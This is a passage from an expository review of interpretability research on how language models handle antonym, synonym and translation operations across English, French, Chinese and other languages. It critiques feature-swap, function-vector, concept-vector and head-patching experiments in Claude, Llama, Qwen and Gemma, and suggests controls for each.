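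The edit set the synonym features to six times their activation in the English synonym prompt, and the model may respond to such high values in ways that never occur in ordinary use. The synonym overtook the antonym only at about four times the normal activation, but this threshold was similar in English, French and Chinese. If the features had worked mainly through English, one would expect French and Chinese to need a higher activation.

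Each feature has an input vector, which determines what it responds to, and an output vector, which determines what it adds to the model's state. Every synonym feature's input vector had a positive inner product with every antonym feature's input vector, so the two groups respond to partly similar inputs. The lowest inner product between their output vectors was only slightly negative, so the output vectors are not simply opposites. Inserting the synonym features is therefore a different edit from subtracting the antonym features a second time.

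For the second edit, the researchers replaced features for size with features for heat. Many features respond only to the words "small" and "hot", but they chose the features with the most influence in the graph. The model then gave an opposite of "hot" in each prompt's language.

The third edit replaced the features that detect the language. The model still produced the opposite of "small", but in the new language. Together with the other two edits, this suggests that the language is separable from the operation and the operand, at least in these prompts.

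### Where the synonym comes from

The original graphs omit an important step. The antonym features help turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, but the method treats attention patterns as fixed. It can show that features for "small" contributed to features for "large", but not why the heads connected them. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness of their method.

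Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt. An attention head compares the hidden state at the position that receives information with the hidden state at each position it could read from. If each state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_k s_i\, s'_k \,(d_i^\top W d'_k)$$

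Here $s_i$ and $d_i$ are the strength and direction of a feature at the receiving position, $s'_k$ and $d'_k$ are those of a feature at the other position, and $W$ belongs to the head. The formula omits terms for errors and constant offsets.

A limited set of attention heads mediated the step from "small" to "large". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features at the receiving position, within the attention calculation only, "grand" became much less likely. The model instead began to predict "petit" itself and loose synonyms such as "peu" ("little" or "few") and "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing "adjective" features at the other position had a similar but smaller effect. The forum post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* (2024) had already described heads that map words such as "hot" to their opposites in models of various sizes.

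In the later experiment, the model produced French synonyms although nobody had inserted any synonym features. The synonym in the synonym swap may therefore have come partly, or even mostly, from suppressing the antonym features, since Lindsey and colleagues report suppression and insertion only in combination. The two experiments used different features and different edits, so the later one doesn't show how much each part contributed to the swap. Inserting the synonym features without suppressing the antonym features would be a better test.

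If suppressing the antonym features caused most of the swap's effect, the result would still be evidence of a shared operation, because suppressing features taken from an English prompt would have stopped the model from finding opposites in French and Chinese. It would be weaker evidence that the synonym operation had transferred from English to the other languages.

The operand edit does not have this problem. Removing the features for "small" would not by itself make the model answer with an opposite of "hot", so that information must have come from the inserted features. The operand edit is therefore the clearest case of transfer from English in this experiment.

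### What the edits leave open

In the first two edits, the prompt's words and quotation marks, and the features that detect them, still indicated which language to use. A French answer shows that the inserted features contained too little information about English to override these cues, though they may have contained some.

The researchers also chose which features to move. An English prompt asking for a synonym may activate English-specific features as well, which they did not move. The result therefore supports the existence of a language-neutral component that is enough to change the answer, but the model's whole representation of the operation could still depend on the language.

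Lindsey and colleagues do not report inserting operation or operand features from a French or Chinese prompt into the English one. Moving features out of English is the stricter test of the output language, but the reverse test would help show whether French and Chinese prompts rely on the same operation features. This is uncertain because few features are common to all three pruned graphs.

The detailed experiment also covers only one adjective and its replacement, in three languages. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 overview on Neuronpedia by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, compares attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Similarly, the graphs for "small" do not establish that the model finds the opposite of "early" or "true" by the same mechanism.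 Lindsey and colleagues do not report a success rate for these edits over many adjectives, which would be more informative.

### English as the default output

The multilingual features for "large" often act more strongly on English words, and the graphs contain further evidence that English is the default. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

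English quotation features, by contrast, have a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English. They act mainly by *double inhibition*, suppressing other features that would suppress the English word. With invented numbers, if a quotation feature lowers an intermediate feature by 0.5, and each unit of that intermediate feature lowers the score of "large" by 0.4, the score rises by 0.2 (−0.5 × −0.4 = +0.2). In one case, the intermediate feature promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and makes it less likely in other languages, especially English.

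This is what one would expect if English were the default and the model needed extra signals mainly to switch to another language. But the evidence consists of connections in the graphs. A more direct test would be to remove the language signal and see which language the model then uses.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, ran a similar experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The model normally continued the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set a group of Spanish features to −2 times their original strength, it switched to English and wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

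The switch to English is consistent with an English default, but it is only one example. The feature group was labelled "Spanish / non-English text" in the graph, and pushing such features below zero could actively favour English, whatever the model would do without a language signal.

### Shared features in open models

Other languages may share features only because the model has learned to process them through English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, and one further model was trained without any English. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters.

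They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active texts that are in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. For a feature equally active in English and French but inactive in the other three, it is $\log 2 / \log 5 \approx 0.43$.

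In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared features can develop without English. English may still become the default output when it dominates the training data. The four-layer models did not show the pattern.

The language-specific features near the output also affected the model's predictions. Harrasse and colleagues set those for one language to zero and added those for another, taken from a translated prompt. Words in the new language ranked much higher, but getting the correct word to rank first usually required further changes or a search over intervention strengths. As in Claude, they found early features for the output language in prompts like "The opposite of 'men' is", but not consistently in other prompts.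 The easily edited language signal in Claude may therefore be partly due to the quotation mark at the end of the prompt.

Some of their evidence for the special role of English is harder to use. They report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and that this figure rises as the share of English increases. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its texts were in each, which is hard to reconcile with such high percentages.

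The model trained on 90% English also failed on the Arabic prompt for the opposite of "men". The prompt did not activate a group of features related to men and women, and a competing group favoured copying "men". Strengthening the missing group and weakening the copying group restored the correct answer, "women". The researchers searched over strengths of up to 30 in each direction. Because the strengthened group is closely related to the answer, this result does not show that the intervention restored a general antonym operation.

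Arabic had a further disadvantage because the tokenizer split its words into more pieces, 1.97 per word versus 1.53 in English. The early layers had to reassemble the words, which weakened the signal reaching the shared features. A model can therefore have shared features in its middle layers and still fail on a particular language.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) studied multilingual antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. They looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer distinguished prompts with a given property from the rest. In 54 prompts, they found neurons for the language and for the concept, but no single neuron for "antonym". The operation could still be spread over several neurons or depend on attention heads, as the later work on Claude suggests.

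No one seems to have published a replication of the antonym-to-synonym swap in an open model. Hanna and colleagues do not report one in their paper, though their code library contains further demonstrations. Harrasse and colleagues changed the language and corrected wrong answers, but did not swap one operation for another.

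## Antonym vectors extracted in one language and applied in another

In the Claude experiment, Lindsey and colleagues could transfer the operation without the language features. A function vector is transferred whole, so if it depends on the language of the examples, it carries that language along with the operation. Opiełka and colleagues tested this on open models in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. In the larger models, function vectors from French antonym pairs pushed the output towards French opposites, even when the input word was English. Concept vectors from the same pairs pushed it towards English opposites, but they had little effect unless the prompt they were applied to already contained examples of the operation.

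### Seven operations in three formats

The experiments cover four models: Llama 3.1 in sizes 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes 7B and 72B. They include seven operations:

- antonym (hot → cold)
- synonym (big → large)
- translation (house → maison)
- category (apple → fruit)
- cause and effect (rain → wet)
- present to past tense (run → ran)
- singular to plural (cat → cats)

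Each operation appears in three prompt formats. Open-ended English prompts contain five solved examples and a query. Open-ended French prompts have the same layout, and some experiments use Spanish instead of French. Multiple-choice prompts are in English and contain three solved examples, each with four options labelled (a) to (d). Each operation has 50 prompts in each format, for a total of 1,050. The word pairs for five of the operations come from the datasets of Todd and colleagues, and GPT-4o generated the pairs for the other two, category and cause.

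In their 2025 preprint, Opiełka and colleagues built function vectors with Todd's procedure but scored the heads on all three formats, not just on English prompts. The English and French antonym vectors therefore use the same heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs. For antonyms, the wider set of prompts hardly changes which heads score highest. They report an 89% overlap between the top 100 heads for English antonyms and the top 100 for antonyms in all three formats.

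In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vector is the sum of the outputs of five attention heads, added at ten times its normal strength. The researchers tried several settings on antonym prompts and chose the combination with the best average effect across the formats. They used the same settings for the other six operations, which may work less well with them.

### A prompt with two operations

Opiełka and colleagues apply the vectors to prompts that mix one operation with English–French translation. Their conference poster gives a simple example: "rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start →". A model could continue with "end" or "début". In this example, the English function vector leads to "end" and the French one to "fin".

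The antonym pairs in the prompt are all in English, and the French words are all translations. No example pairs an English word with a French opposite, so the model produced "fin" by combining the antonym relation from one set of examples with the French from the other.

The paper reports that, before any intervention, Llama 3.1 70B responded to the query "salty" with a probability of 49% for "sa", the beginning of the French translation "salé", and 2% for "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probabilities rose most with each antonym vector, in percentage points.

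| Vector | English pairs | French pairs | English multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | su +31, dou +27, frais +5, fade +5 | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The French function vector affected the operation as well as the language, moving the model from a French translation to French opposites. "Su" and "dou" probably begin "sucré" and "doux". The vector's five largest gains add up to 71 points, and all tokens other than "sa" started with only 51% between them, so at least 20 points must have come from "sa". A vector that contained only "answer in French" could have left "salé" in first place, since it is also French.

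The multiple-choice function vector shows a similar mixture. It mostly boosted the opening bracket that begins the answers in its extraction prompts, and no opposite of "salty" was among the tokens it boosted most.

These figures are for one word, at the layer where each kind of vector had its strongest effect when extracted from English. Averaged over 100 prompts for each operation, function vectors gave the largest gains when they came from English open-ended prompts. Vectors from other formats often had a much weaker effect, most of all those from multiple-choice prompts. Part of the loss for French vectors is due to scoring, because the measure tracks only the English answer and "sucré" does not count.

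### French answers from a Spanish vector

To measure the language effect, Opiełka and colleagues tracked the probability of the French version of the expected answer, such as a French antonym. In the two large models, French function vectors raised this probability substantially. Adding function vectors extracted from Spanish prompts to the same mixed prompts raised it almost as much.

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain a generic signal for translation or for a foreign language. If the vectors instead contained a precise instruction such as "opposite, in Spanish", one would expect "dulce" for "salty" and no particular gain for French. Laiyk and colleagues similarly find that translation vectors are largely independent of the output language.

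The last two examples in the test prompt end in French words, and the model leans towards a French answer even without an added vector. A Spanish vector might contain something like "not English", with the prompt supplying French as the alternative. It might also strengthen the translation pattern already in the prompt. Either effect would produce the observed result, even if the vector doesn't specify a language.

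But the French in the prompt can't fully explain the outputs. The prompt for "salty" was the same in every run, yet the English function vector led to "sweet" and the French one to "su" and "dou", so the vectors must differ. It is unclear whether that difference represents "French", "not English" or "translate".

A zero-shot English prompt would be a cleaner test, because it contains no French and no competing operation. The 2025 preprint reports zero-shot antonym results of 50% for the function vector in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, so function vectors can start the operation without examples in the prompt. But these figures do not show which language the model answers in after a French or Spanish vector is added. The 2026 paper plots zero-shot effects for all the operations but lists the promoted tokens only for the mixed prompt. Adding French and Spanish antonym vectors to zero-shot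 English prompts, and counting English, French and Spanish opposites separately, would settle the question.

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* reports that function vectors extracted in one language remained effective in prompts in another. However, its task was emotion classification, which is less informative than an antonym task about how a model chooses the language of a word.

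### Synonyms and the other operations

Opiełka and colleagues plot the results for individual operations as curves over the layers and give no separate numbers for synonyms. Overall, they found that function vectors kept their effect across formats only for some operations in some models, while concept vectors did so more often. The clearest evidence is the list of tokens for "salty", which concerns antonyms.

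The mixed prompt is less informative for synonyms because the competing operation is always translation into French, which gives the same words as a French synonym would. If a French synonym vector makes "salé" more likely after "salty", it may only have strengthened the translation the model was about to give anyway.

Translation hardly fits the design. If the first three examples are also English–French translations, the prompt contains no conflict for a vector to override.

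The two grammatical operations raise a different problem. A French plural is often the singular plus "s", as in "chat" and "chats". If the tokenizer splits off the "s", a model that only copies the singular still produces the correct first token. For category and cause, the main difficulty is that a word can have several reasonable answers. For example, rain both makes things wet and causes floods.

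In Qwen 2.5 72B, the causal scores for category were unusually high on the French and multiple-choice datasets, so Opiełka and colleagues left both out when selecting heads. The five strongest heads were the same with and without them.

### Small and large models

The push towards French appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B but was negligible in the 7B and 8B models. This difference may have a simpler explanation than smaller models having more language-neutral function vectors, which would be surprising.

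The number of heads in the function vector also differs between the models. The search for the best settings selected five heads in both large models, three in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Llama 3.1 8B, so the vector for Llama 3.1 8B is the average output of a single head. If other heads contribute the language signal, that vector would omit it. Comparing the models with the same share of heads in each would help to separate the two explanations. So would measuring how well each model finds French antonyms, since a model that rarely gives "sucré" for "salé" has little French behaviour to transfer.

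### Patching one head at a time

Opiełka and colleagues also patched individual heads between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. This often made the correct answer in the application language much more likely, even though the patched activation came from another language.

They computed the average indirect effect as for function vectors, but with clean prompts in one format and scrambled prompts in another. They scrambled prompts by replacing the example inputs and keeping the outputs, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". If the average head activation comes from French antonym prompts, the score is the increase in the probability of "dirty". For each combination of formats, the table gives the average indirect effect of the strongest head and how many of the five strongest heads are also among the function vector's top five.

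| Extraction format | Application format | Largest effect | Function-vector heads in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the top-five concept-vector heads appeared in any row. One head in layer 31 was among the five strongest in every combination, so the model appears to use some of the same heads for English, French and multiple-choice prompts.

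The words left in the scrambled prompt partly explain why the effect from French into English is 0.41 even though the answers to "salty" were in French. Scrambling removes the consistent relation between inputs and outputs but leaves every word in English, so the examples still indicate that answers should be in English. The researchers replace the output of one head, and thousands of others continue to process those English words. A head whose output encoded "opposite, in French" could therefore still help the model reach "dirty", with the rest of the model supplying the language.

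The score also measures only the expected word, so the table would not show whether the same patch had raised "sale", the French for "dirty".

Steering is a much stronger intervention because it adds the outputs of five heads at ten times their normal strength. The prompt it adds them to also makes French a likely answer already. Both results would be possible if the heads' output combines the operation with a modest amount of information about language, which the prompt would override at normal strength but not at ten times that strength.

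Applying a vector in French prompts rather than English ones seems to halve its effect, whatever the source of the activation. Vectors extracted from English multiple-choice prompts had an effect of 0.23 in English prompts and 0.12 in French ones. This suggests that the difference between 0.41 for French into English and 0.22 for English into French comes from the language of the application prompts, not from easier transfer in one direction. The model might be less confident in French, the answers might split into more tokens, or the machine-translated answer might not be the one the model prefers.

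The figures also warrant caution because each is the maximum over all heads in one model, with no measure of spread and no English into English or French into French figures for comparison. The average indirect effect of 0.41 is a mean over operations, not a result for antonyms alone. That value is far above the 0.037 that Todd and colleagues found for the strongest head in Llama 2 70B, but they used a different model and scrambled the prompts differently.

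Patching a head inserts the clean average and also removes what the head would have output on the scrambled prompt, which may have been misleading. Patching in the average for a different operation would show how much of the gain comes from the removal.

The effects are very small in multiple-choice prompts, plausibly because the model has to find which of four options is the opposite and then give its letter. A head that supplies "antonym" helps with only part of that, and it may interfere if it also pushes the model to answer with a word.

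### What "nearly orthogonal" refers to

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept are "nearly orthogonal" when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In the abstract, they describe this result as applying to different input formats and count language as a format, but the finding does not show that the English and French antonym vectors are nearly orthogonal.

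The 2025 preprint reports nearly the reverse for open-ended prompts in different languages. Opiełka and colleagues compared function vectors for antonyms and categories in English and a second language, French for antonyms and Spanish for categories. The vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by operation across languages. Those from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate group, in which the antonym and category vectors were very similar. These function vectors used many more heads than the later ones, 100 instead of five in the 70B model, so the similarities may not hold exactly for the later vectors.

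How can English and French vectors be similar and still lead to answers in different languages? Suppose that the English vector is (3, 1, 0) and the French one is (3, 0, 1), where the first number stands for the operation and the other two for the languages. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9.$$

The antonym vectors are 90% similar, but each contains a clear language component. Applying a vector at ten times normal strength increases that component from 1 to 10. Similarity alone therefore doesn't predict the language of the answer.

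A low similarity is also hard to interpret. In the 2026 paper, Opiełka and colleagues examined three heads that were among the ten strongest in all three formats. The heads' outputs grouped by operation within multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the same operation were nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. They infer that any format-independent representation in these heads is not linearly accessible. Yet patching a head from multiple-choice into English open-ended prompts still raised the correct answer by up to 0.23. Either the later layers can use both versions of the operation, or much of the gain came from removing the head's original output.

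Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was one of the listed words instead of a letter. The function vectors still formed a separate group, so the letter answers alone do not explain the separation.

### Choosing heads by similarity

Activation patching selects heads that change the answer. To find heads that represent an operation in the same way across formats, Opiełka and colleagues used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. It tests whether prompts that produce similar activity also share a property, in this case the operation.

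For each head, they record the output $v_i$ at the last token of every prompt $i$ and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. This gives a large table of similarities, the matrix $\text{RSM}$. A second matrix, the design matrix $\text{DM}$, contains the ideal pattern:

$$\text{RSM}_{ik} = \cos(v_i, v_k), \qquad \text{DM}_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if prompts } i \text{ and } k \text{ share an operation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

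The head's score is the correlation between the two, counting each pair of prompts once:

$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho(\text{RSM}_{\ell j}, \text{DM})$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the similarities. The following invented example has four prompts and two heads.

| Pair of prompts | Same operation | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
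|---|---|---|---|
| English antonym, French antonym | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| English category, French category | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| English antonym, English category | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| French antonym, French category | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| English antonym, French category | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| French antonym, English category | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In head A, the two highest similarities are between prompts that share an operation, and the score is 0.83, the maximum possible with this design matrix. In head B, prompts in the same language are most similar, and the score is −0.41. Head B might still be essential for producing the right answer, since the score doesn't measure a head's effect on the output.

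In the preprint, the highest score for the verbal operations in the Llama models was 0.75. For "previous" and "next", which are more abstract relations, no head scored above 0.16, although the 70B model could answer many of the questions. The models therefore don't have this kind of shared representation for every task they can perform, or at least not one that cosine similarity detects.

The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Most of these heads are different from those in the function vector, though they lie in similar layers. The table shows how many heads appear in both rankings.

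| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The separation is clear only for the strongest heads. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about two (100 × 100 / 5,120), but the actual sets share six. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so random sets would share about ten, but the actual sets share 28. Heads that score high on one measure are thus somewhat more likely to score high on the other.

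### Concept vectors in prompts in another language

For "salty", concept vectors from every extraction format led to English opposites. The French vector raised "sweet" by 54 points and the English one raised it by 49. Across the models and operations, concept vectors had a smaller effect than function vectors from matching prompts, but their effect varied less with the format. The concept vectors also barely raised the French versions of the answers.

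Some of this stability follows from how the heads were selected. Opiełka and colleagues chose them because their outputs were similar in English, French and multiple-choice prompts, so we would expect the resulting vectors to be similar too. The selection does not guarantee that the vectors change the model's answers, or that they work in a language that wasn't used to choose the heads.

In a further experiment, the researchers built prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. One prompt ends with "vivo" ("alive"), for which the expected answer is "muerto" ("dead"). Adding concept vectors from English antonym prompts shifted the model's output towards the Spanish antonym, and not towards the English antonym or the English translation. Both concept and function vectors had weaker effects than in the original test.

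The Spanish result is the best evidence in the paper that an antonym vector can be independent of its extraction language, because three things favored an English answer: the vector came from English examples, the competing answers were in English, and English may well be the model's default language. However, the data were imperfect, since the sample prompt translates "probablemente" into English as "probable" instead of "probably", and "probable" is also a Spanish word.

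The language of the answer must have come from the prompt, whose examples pair Spanish words with Spanish antonyms. In the feature swap in Claude, the prompt also determined the language, while the swapped features determined the operation.

In the preprint, multiple-choice vectors had almost no effect on antonym prompts, but in the 2026 paper, the multiple-choice concept vector raised "sweet" by 35 points. Between the two versions, the researchers changed the number of heads, the operations used to select them and the layout of the mixed prompt. French vectors worked in both versions, so transfer between languages appears to be more reliable than transfer from multiple-choice prompts.

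### The need for examples in the prompt

Concept vectors have little effect in zero-shot prompts. In the preprint, the antonym concept vector reached 14% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in the 70B model, while the function vector reached 50% and 58%. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector can start an operation, whereas a concept vector can only strengthen one already in the prompt.

The "salty" and "vivo" results are limited evidence of transfer because the prompts already contained three antonym examples. A vector for "continue the first pattern" or "do not translate" would also have made "sweet" more likely. Concept vectors group by operation, which is evidence against that explanation, but a stricter control would be to add the French concept vector for category to a prompt with antonyms and translations. If that also made "sweet" more likely, the effect would have little to do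 with antonyms.

### Detection and execution, or a backup

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for why a model would have heads that represent an operation consistently but have no measurable effect when patched, and they don't decide between them. In the first, concept-vector heads detect the operation and function-vector heads execute it. In the second, the two sets work independently, and the concept-vector heads belong to a redundant circuit that might take over if the main one failed.

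The preprint offers some support for detection. The model gave answers marked wrong on 132 of 300 open-ended prompts, but the concept vectors still grouped these prompts by operation. The model seems to have recognized the operation without carrying it out correctly, although some of these answers may have been valid opposites that the answer key did not list. The preprint also reports that the heads most sensitive to the answer's language are in late layers, after the heads for verbal operations. One would expect that order if a model first identifies the operation and then chooses the wording.

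Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, describe a mechanism close to detection followed by execution in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They converted the outputs of attention heads into tokens and looked for heads whose top tokens named the task. For the prompt "The antonym of push is", these tokens included "opposite", "reverse" and similar words in Russian, Vietnamese and Spanish. On average, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of these heads. Strengthening them made the heads that retrieve the answer more likely to produce the correct word. The mix of languages among the tokens suggests that the detected operation is not tied to English.

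It is unclear whether these are the concept-vector heads. Yang and colleagues chose them by a different criterion, and they raised accuracy in zero-shot prompts, where concept vectors mostly fail. The heads' effects accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) offers a less direct parallel. They gave three models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and translated the rule and its examples into five other languages. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and language, patching a single middle layer changed whether the model treated the condition as true, without transferring the answer word. A separate direction switched the answer between "dog" and "cat". In Gemma 3 4B it worked almost perfectly for the same pair when the prompt was in another language, but it failed for a new pair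 of words in all three models. Testing the condition and choosing the word therefore look like different steps. The answer words were always in English, so the experiment can't show how a model chooses the language.

Opiełka and colleagues give three reasons for the backup explanation. The two sets of heads are in similar layers, so they could work in parallel, and patching never identified the concept-vector heads. They also cite work on instructions by Davidson and colleagues, which suggests that a model can have several separate mechanisms for the same task. The patching result is weaker evidence than it seems, because restoring heads one at a time would miss a group that only works together.

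Removing the heads is a better test. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues did this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), using 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns, such as continuing AAABAAA with B, with words or symbols in place of the letters. The researchers selected concept heads by their similarity across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They then set increasing numbers of these heads to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

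Removing concept heads was more harmful than removing random heads in all 17 models. On average, the extra loss peaked at 20.7 percentage points, with 19.5% of the heads removed. For function-vector heads, it peaked at 42.6 points, with 12.5% removed. Concept heads therefore have a causal role in this task, though a smaller one than function-vector heads. The result is less clear-cut because the sets are large. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19.5% is about 1,000 heads, which may include many function-vector heads. The random heads were also distributed differently across the layers than the concept heads.

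The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the backup explanation. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 125 strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. A working backup should have prevented at least some of this drop. However, Pinier and colleagues tested patterns rather than word relations, so antonyms might behave differently.

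The evidence thus leans towards the detection-and-execution account, but no one appears to have directly tested the link between the two sets of heads for antonyms. One could remove the concept-vector heads while the model reads French antonym examples and check whether the function-vector heads still produce their usual output. If they did, the two mechanisms would be independent. If the output still encoded French but no longer encoded the antonym operation, that would be strong evidence that a shared representation of "opposite" feeds a language-specific step.

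## Translation vectors applied to new output languages

In translation, the output language is part of the task, so a vector extracted from English–French word pairs might encode "translate into French" or something more general. Laiyk and colleagues added such vectors to English words and checked how highly the model ranked the correct translations in ten languages. On average, the translations moved up the ranking in all ten, although seven had not appeared in any extraction prompt. But the vectors also promoted English words, sometimes including the word to be translated, so it is unclear whether they really encode translation.

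### Ten answers from one prompt

The experiment covered three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. For each model, Laiyk and colleagues built one function vector for each language pair, using 4,705 English–French word pairs, 5,154 English–German pairs and 5,200 English–Spanish pairs. They took the procedure and the word pairs from Todd and colleagues.

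Hidden states grow longer in later layers, so a vector of fixed length would have less influence there. To compensate, they made the length of the added vector proportional to that of the hidden state:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\hat v_t, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the addition is half as long as the hidden state at every layer, which makes the layers easier to compare.

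The test set contained 120 other English words, each in a zero-shot prompt, with translations into Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The measure for each translation was how many places its first token rose in rank when the vector was added.

The ten languages share one prompt per word, so the researchers look up all ten answers in a single list of probabilities. Only one token can be first, so rank suits this design better than accuracy. But a better rank does not show that the vector would make the model translate into a chosen language, or output any translation at all.

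### Which languages gained most

The gains were largest for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, and smaller for Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. Laiyk and colleagues plot the gains as curves over the layers and do not discuss exact values for each language. They attribute the difference to the starting ranks, since the correct token ranked much lower in the first five languages without the vector.

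Suppose a vector moves the Hindi translation from 4,000th place to 1,000th and the Spanish one from 40th to 10th. Both ranks fall to a quarter of their former value, but Hindi gains 3,000 places and Spanish gains 30. The Spanish word is also far more likely to appear in the output. A larger gain for Hindi is therefore not evidence that the vector contains more information about Hindi. The two improvements would be equal if measured by the logarithm of the rank.

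Scoring only the first token causes a further problem in some scripts. For "shoes", the tokens that gained most in Tiny Aya included the Devanagari letter ज, which begins जूते, the Hindi for "shoes". They also included स, च, प, म and क. Some of these could begin related words, such as चप्पल ("sandals"), but a general rise in single Devanagari letters would also improve the rank of ज. So part of the gain for Hindi may come from a shift toward the script rather than toward the correct word.

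All three vectors produced most of their gains when added in a similar band of middle layers. This is expected if the vector triggers a computation in later layers, as Todd and colleagues argued for antonyms, because a vector added near the end leaves too few layers to find the translation. The shared peak doesn't show that the later layers find the German and Hindi words in the same way, since an instruction such as "translate into French" would also need later layers to carry it out.

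### What the vector does to "fridge"

Laiyk and colleagues also list the tokens whose probabilities rose most, and they read these lists as evidence of a broadly multilingual translation effect. The list for "fridge" in Gemma 2 2B has twenty tokens, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Tokens |
|---|---|
| English words | refrigerator (1st), fridge (3rd), Refrigerator, Fridge |
| Whole words in other languages | refrigerador (2nd), réfrigérateur (4th), Kühlschrank, frigo, 冰箱 |
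| Beginnings of words in other languages | холоди (Russian), frigor (Italian or Portuguese), kø (Danish), kjø (Norwegian), hű (Hungarian) |
| Unclear | refriger, fri, Frig, ф, f, la |

A vector that encoded "name this concept", in any language, would account for all of the first three groups, because it would favour the operand and its synonyms in English and translations in other languages. If the vector encoded "translate into French", only "réfrigérateur" and "frigo" should have gained much. If it encoded "translate into some other language", the list should contain no English words, but "refrigerator" gained most and "fridge" itself came third.

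Other lists contain words that are related to the operand but don't name the concept. For "spinach", Tiny Aya's list contains "kale", "greens" and the Korean word for the colour green. For "spoon", Gemma's contains "fork" and "shovel". The vector may in part just direct the model towards related words, where a bare prompt might lead it to punctuation or the start of a sentence.

Some examples look more like translation. For "password" in Llama 3.2 3B, the Spanish "contraseña" gained 21 percentage points, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech tokens listed with it gained half a point or less. This would be strong evidence of transfer if the vector came from French or German pairs, but if it came from English–Spanish pairs, it would mostly be translation into the output language of the extraction prompts, with a faint effect in other languages. In Gemma, the token that gained most for "password"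 was "parola", which can begin the Italian "parola d'ordine". None of the vectors came from Italian pairs.

Two controls would help distinguish these readings. One is to track the rank of the English operand and its English synonyms alongside the ten translations. The other is to add a vector for a different operation, such as finding synonyms, and measure the same translations. If the synonym vector raised the rank of "Kühlschrank" as much as the translation vector did, the effect would have little to do with translation itself.

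### Shared attention heads

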